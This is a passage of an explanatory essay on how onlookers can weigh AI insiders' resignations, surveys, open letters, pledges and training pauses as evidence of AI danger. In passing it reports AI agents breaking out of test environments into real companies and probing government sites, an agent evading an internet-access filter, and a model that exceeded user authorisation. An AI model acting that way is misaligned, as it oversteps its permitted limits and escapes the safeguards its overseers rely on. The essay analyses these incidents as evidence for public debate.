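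Other technologists doubt that AI will improve itself as explosively as Anthropic's staff fear. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, told Mint that many bottlenecks would take years to solve. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about human extinction from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

If these arguments are right, the danger is small or remote whatever executives do. An onlooker can compare the arguments with how new systems behave. Marks pointed out, for example, that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. This counts somewhat against the view that AI systems are tools that do only what people tell them. It doesn't refute LeCun, because a model can cause damage while trying to get a high test score, without wanting power for its own sake.

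LeCun builds AI and thinks it safe, so his conduct fits his beliefs and needs no special explanation, but it adds very little to his arguments. Hubinger also works at an AI company and thinks AI may kill everyone, so working on AI is no guide to which of them is right. In late 2025, LeCun left Meta and started a company to build a different kind of AI, when he could have had a comfortable career working on language models. This is good evidence that he sincerely thinks language models are limited, but weak evidence about whether some other design could be dangerous.

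People who dismiss the danger can have a financial interest too. Masad's company uses Anthropic's models to serve its customers, so it benefits if those customers see AI as useful and manageable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) advises scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they assess. That advice applies equally to Masad and Hubinger.

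O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Another 4% named alignment and control. More chose malicious use, misuse or misinformation. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

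These results don't necessarily contradict the survey that Alexander cites, because the surveys asked different questions. In the one Alexander cites, more than half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, but a researcher can believe that and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because doing so treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. A researcher who answers 10% may mean little more than that she can't rule it out.

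Their own survey had a response rate under 8% and closed two years before the incidents that alarmed staff in 2026. Both surveys reached mostly academics, who seldom see a company's unreleased systems. The 3% figure is good evidence that extinction was not what most working researchers were thinking about in 2024, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was.

### What 111 experts knew about the danger

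The shared-fate argument assumes that people who know how to build AI also know how it could go wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 experts how well they knew certain ideas from machine learning and from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

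Everyone surveyed knew at least something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it doesn't match the detailed results. Those who knew less about safety research tended to be less concerned.

| Statement | Agreed, among those familiar with a safety concept | Agreed, among the rest |
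|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 15% (scalable oversight) | 41% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 29% (instrumental convergence) | 41% |

Overall, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly (−0.23) with the view that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

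Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. It is just as possible that people read the research because they are already worried. He gave participants a short passage to read, and even those who read a vivid warning about AI hardly changed their views. This counts slightly against his explanation, though one passage is much less than the whole body of research.

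The sample is another reason for doubt. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. About ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study. These researchers knew the safety concepts and rated the danger much higher than the other participants did, so they may account for much of the correlation.

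Sceptics can also find support in the results, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning itself. A safety researcher may understand arguments about future systems better than existing systems, while an engineer may understand existing systems better than those arguments. Anyone reassured by an engineer's calm could ask him what he thinks of instrumental convergence, because if he has never heard of it, he may not have examined the danger.

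## Resignations, open letters and pauses in AI

Most AI developers would probably keep working whether the danger was large or small, so an onlooker might learn more from the few who resign. A researcher who leaves OpenAI or Anthropic gives up money, colleagues and influence, and hardly anyone would do that over a risk they thought trivial. A company also gives something up when it halts training or holds back a product. Resignations and pauses are better evidence of sincerity than carrying on is, but the size of the danger is harder to infer from them.

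### What a resignation can show

When a hazard is local, a worker's decision to quit because of it shows the least danger she could believe she faces, and a decision to stay shows the most. Suppose a worker values her life at $10 million and gives up $20,000 a year in extra pay only to get away from a tank that may explode. She must think the tank adds at least a 1 in 500 chance of death each year.

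A shared hazard gives no such limit. The engineer in the earlier example put the danger at 20% and expected quitting to bring her $10 worth of safety and save 8,000 lives. If quitting costs her $1 million in shares, she can't be doing it for her own safety. If she does it for other people, she pays $125 per life. If she put the danger at 0.2% and her influence shrank in proportion, she would expect to save 80 lives at $12,500 each. A conscientious person might resign in either case, so an onlooker can tell that she takes the danger seriously, but not whether she puts it at 20% or 0.2%.

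An AI researcher might resign because she doesn't want to take part in the work, even if she doesn't expect to save anyone by leaving. To find out how large she thinks the danger is, an observer has to read what she says when she leaves.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. In June, The New York Times reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

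He kept the shares in the end. After the news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take back any vested shares, which are those an employee has already earned. But he had expected to lose his when he refused to sign, so his refusal is good evidence of sincerity.

The non-disparagement agreements also made silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether former OpenAI staff who didn't complain were content or had signed one. If nine in ten worried former staff signed and the rest spoke out, there were ten worried people for every public critic.

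### Two months short of the shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Axios, staff there must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon said he had been there for four. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he left OpenAI only in July, which would make his time at Anthropic shorter. If his own account is right, he could have waited until November, received his first shares and then resigned just as publicly.

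By leaving Anthropic early, he could say that he no longer gained from a high valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so the warning was unlikely to make him richer. It did bring him attention, with more than 115 million views in about a day, and some people would gladly give up money for that. But Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he also decided to leave the AI industry, where his skills were presumably worth most.

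Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* gives the researcher's reasons for leaving. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry agreed to slow down. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

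In the Axios interview, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. The headline calls him a whistleblower, which suggests that he exposed wrongdoing, but he was making a forecast about competition, which outsiders can assess nearly as well as he can.

Coxon's real inside information was about how frightened the remaining staff were, and Hubinger and Marks soon confirmed much of it from inside Anthropic. Onlookers therefore learned more from the replies to his resignation than from the resignation itself.

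### A resignation on the first day of a conference

Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a post on X late on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reproduces the opening of the post. McCoy suspected that "we are on track for permanent human disempowerment" and had begun to feel that the work at OpenAI was no longer helping to prevent it.

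McCoy's post describes people living on under machine rule, possibly in comfort, and sums up the fear as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". Someone who thinks this outcome is likely might put the chance of extinction quite low, so McCoy doesn't belong on a list of insiders who expect AI to kill everyone.

McCoy also had something to promote. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, a report in Hindi, says that McCoy planned to work full-time on Coevolution, a project meant to help people and AI develop together. Its first conference opened in San Francisco on the day of the resignation, and McCoy said that the response to it had prompted the decision to leave. A person building a movement needs supporters, and a warning that humanity is about to lose control of its future may attract them. We should therefore give the warning a little less weight, much as we would with reassurance from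 an employee who holds shares in the company. The reduction should be small because people usually start such projects after they form the belief.

McCoy's post had about 291,000 views by the next day, roughly a four-hundredth of Coxon's total over a similar period. Someone who follows AI only through the largest news stories would have heard of Coxon but not McCoy. Both were researchers at leading companies, and the size of their audiences is a poor guide to which of them had better evidence.

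### Counting the people who leave

People leave AI companies for many reasons. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists senior departures from OpenAI that year. Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser, two of its most important commercial executives, announced in the same week of August that they were leaving. The head of marketing left to recover from cancer. Joshua Achiam, who had led safety teams, left after almost nine years and said that he could work on AI safety from outside a leading company.

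OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, also left in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes his exit as part of a larger leadership shake-up. Safety chiefs can leave because a company is reorganising its teams, so a departure like this is not necessarily a warning about AI's dangers.

Other people who resign speak only later. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned around the end of August 2026 and published his criticism in late November. Anyone counting in October would have recorded him as silent. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, and his doubts grew.

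The letter is therefore evidence partly of what he saw at Anthropic and partly of what he heard afterwards. He may have swapped one group's shared opinions for another's. He changed his mind in more than one direction, which counts slightly in his favour. IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* says that he also came to think he had judged Altman too harshly.

Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, but this is an impression, not a measured rate. Citing the company's share-sale filing, Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that it has about 5,300 employees, up from about 1,000 in November 2024. At least three people left in 2026 and publicly gave a warning or criticism on safety grounds: Coxon, Zarkesh and Mrinank Sharma. Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February, wrote that the "world is in peril" and went to study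 poetry.

Suppose that each employee has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of resigning with a public warning if the danger is small, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is large. These rates are invented to illustrate how much evidence three such resignations provide, and the table assumes that people decide independently.

| What the onlooker learns | Probability if the danger is small | Probability if it is large | Chance of a large danger, starting from 20% |
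|---|---|---|---|
| One employee, chosen in advance, resigns with a warning | 0.05% | 0.1% | 33% |
| At least one of 5,300 does so | 93% | 99.5% | 21% |
| Exactly three of 5,300 do so | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| Exactly three of 3,000 do so | 13% | 22% | 31% |

With a staff this large, somebody will probably resign with a warning each year, so hearing about one such person hardly changes the estimate. The last two rows show that the same three resignations are mildly reassuring in a company of 5,300 and mildly alarming in one of 3,000. Anthropic grew so fast that its average size in 2026 could be nearer to either figure. Three cases are too few to show whether we should be reassured or alarmed, and the true number may be higher, because some people will have given their reasons only to friends.

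The first row applies to people who already knew the person who resigned. When David Robinson left OpenAI and wrote about it in The Atlantic, Matias (2026) called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew, and argued that when someone like that decides a problem is too deep to solve from the inside, others need to notice. This is reasonable for Matias because he had formed his opinion of Robinson before the resignation. The second row applies to strangers who hear of Robinson only because he resigned.

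### A letter that staff could sign and stay

Employees can also express alarm without resigning. In July 2026 people at several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

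Signing the letter is evidence about the size of the danger, but staying in the job is not. In the earlier example of five competing companies, only the heads who feared the larger danger would have welcomed a halt that bound everyone. A researcher who signs the letter and stays in her job is behaving like those heads.

The signers asked for a means of slowing down, but they may not have wanted to use it soon. Someone who thought the danger was fairly small could sign as a precaution, and so could someone who worried more about hacking than extinction. Signing also required much less sacrifice than resigning, particularly once hundreds of colleagues had signed.

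Most staff did not sign. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, about three-quarters of its 5,300 people would not have signed. Some of them presumably disagreed with the letter, while others may have been too busy or too cautious to sign. An anonymous vote of all staff would separate these groups.

A current employee's change of mind can be informative too. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He added that he wasn't sure. His salary and shares can't explain the change, since he had those before. New information probably moved him, as it did the doctors who gave up smoking, and the recent break-ins by AI agents are an obvious candidate.

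### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It changed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous AI. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change seems to have been about competition. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Zarkesh's letter, says Zarkesh cites the new pledge as a case of competitive pressure moving the company's safety limits. In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the front of the field without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. If staff believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, any safety measure that might lose it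 the lead starts to look dangerous.

The new wording didn't delay Anthropic's training, but it lost the company some trust. It also made it harder to judge Anthropic's safeguards from its conduct. Suppose that under the old promise, Anthropic always continued training when its safeguards were adequate, and broke the promise one time in five when they weren't. It was then five times as likely to continue with adequate safeguards as with inadequate ones. Under the new wording, it would continue in both cases if rivals were close behind, so an onlooker would learn nothing about the safeguards from seeing it continue.

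None of this shows that Anthropic thinks the danger has shrunk. A company that feared extinction but believed that stopping while others continued would achieve nothing might have rewritten the pledge in the same way.

### Pauses after the break-ins

The pauses of August and September 2026 had much more specific causes. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic stopped its external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

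OpenAI's pause did not last long. Nolan reports that on 28 August the company began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of something existing models had already done.

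Each pause set the companies back some weeks in a close race, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But another break-in could have hurt them more, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. So even a company that saw no risk of extinction would have had good reasons to pause.

Suppose that after such incidents a company would pause 80% of the time if its staff thought the long-term danger small, and 90% if they thought it large. If the onlooker trusts their judgement, a pause raises her estimate of the chance of a large danger from 20% to only 22%, while carrying on without a pause would lower it to 11%. The pauses were likely either way, so they were weak evidence of a large danger.

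The break-ins themselves are more useful to her, because she can read the technical reports on them without guessing at anyone's motives. Models' attacks on real companies during a test show that developers can't yet keep their systems within the limits they set. Hubinger's fear of superintelligence depends on this, though the attacks don't show that he is right.

### A shelved model and its successor

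Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

Holding back the model was probably more expensive for OpenAI than the August pause, because the company had already paid to develop the model and gave up whatever it would have earned. OpenAI also based the decision on its own tests, whose results it might have been able to keep private. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes this fault seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because a company would have commercial reasons to hold back an agent that exceeds its instructions even if the agent posed no such risk.

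The delay was short. On 26 November, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. *AI #197*, a week later, described Astra 6.2 as more intelligent but in many ways less useful than what came before. We can infer from the release that at least part of the September pause had ended, but not when training resumed or which safeguards had satisfied OpenAI. An onlooker would also want to know whether 6.2 passed the tests that 6.1 had failed.

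### Anthropic slows its next model

Around the start of December, Amodei announced that Anthropic would take several steps to slow the development of its next model for safety reasons, according to IT之家. According to 杨, the efforts that Zarkesh credits as real investments in safety include delaying the next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and admitting outside evaluators. Amodei also published a second essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", with five proposals for legislation.

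These steps concern a system that doesn't exist yet, so they are more direct evidence about the long-term danger than a pause to investigate a break-in. They are also more voluntary. Delaying a new model can be very expensive for a company about to sell shares, and a company that thought the risk trivial would have less reason to delay.

However, a well-publicised delay can offset some of that cost by helping Anthropic to hire. Sukheja quotes a post in which Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This may also be an excellent way to improve the industry. The company also had critics to answer. In October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine of its actions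 over the previous year that he said undermined its safety commitments.

Rival companies view each other's gestures with the same suspicion. OpenAI published figures on changes in its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means progress, and OpenAI suggested that companies could use the measure to help set a common pace. Zarkesh says that people at Anthropic tended to see such a disclosure as competitive strategy. They had a reason to be suspicious, because if OpenAI was sincere, they would have to face the uncomfortable question of whether their own racing had made anyone safer.

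The figures are useful whichever interpretation is right. If companies regularly publish them and outside evaluators can check them, anyone can see whether progress slowed during an announced pause and how quickly the company caught up afterwards.
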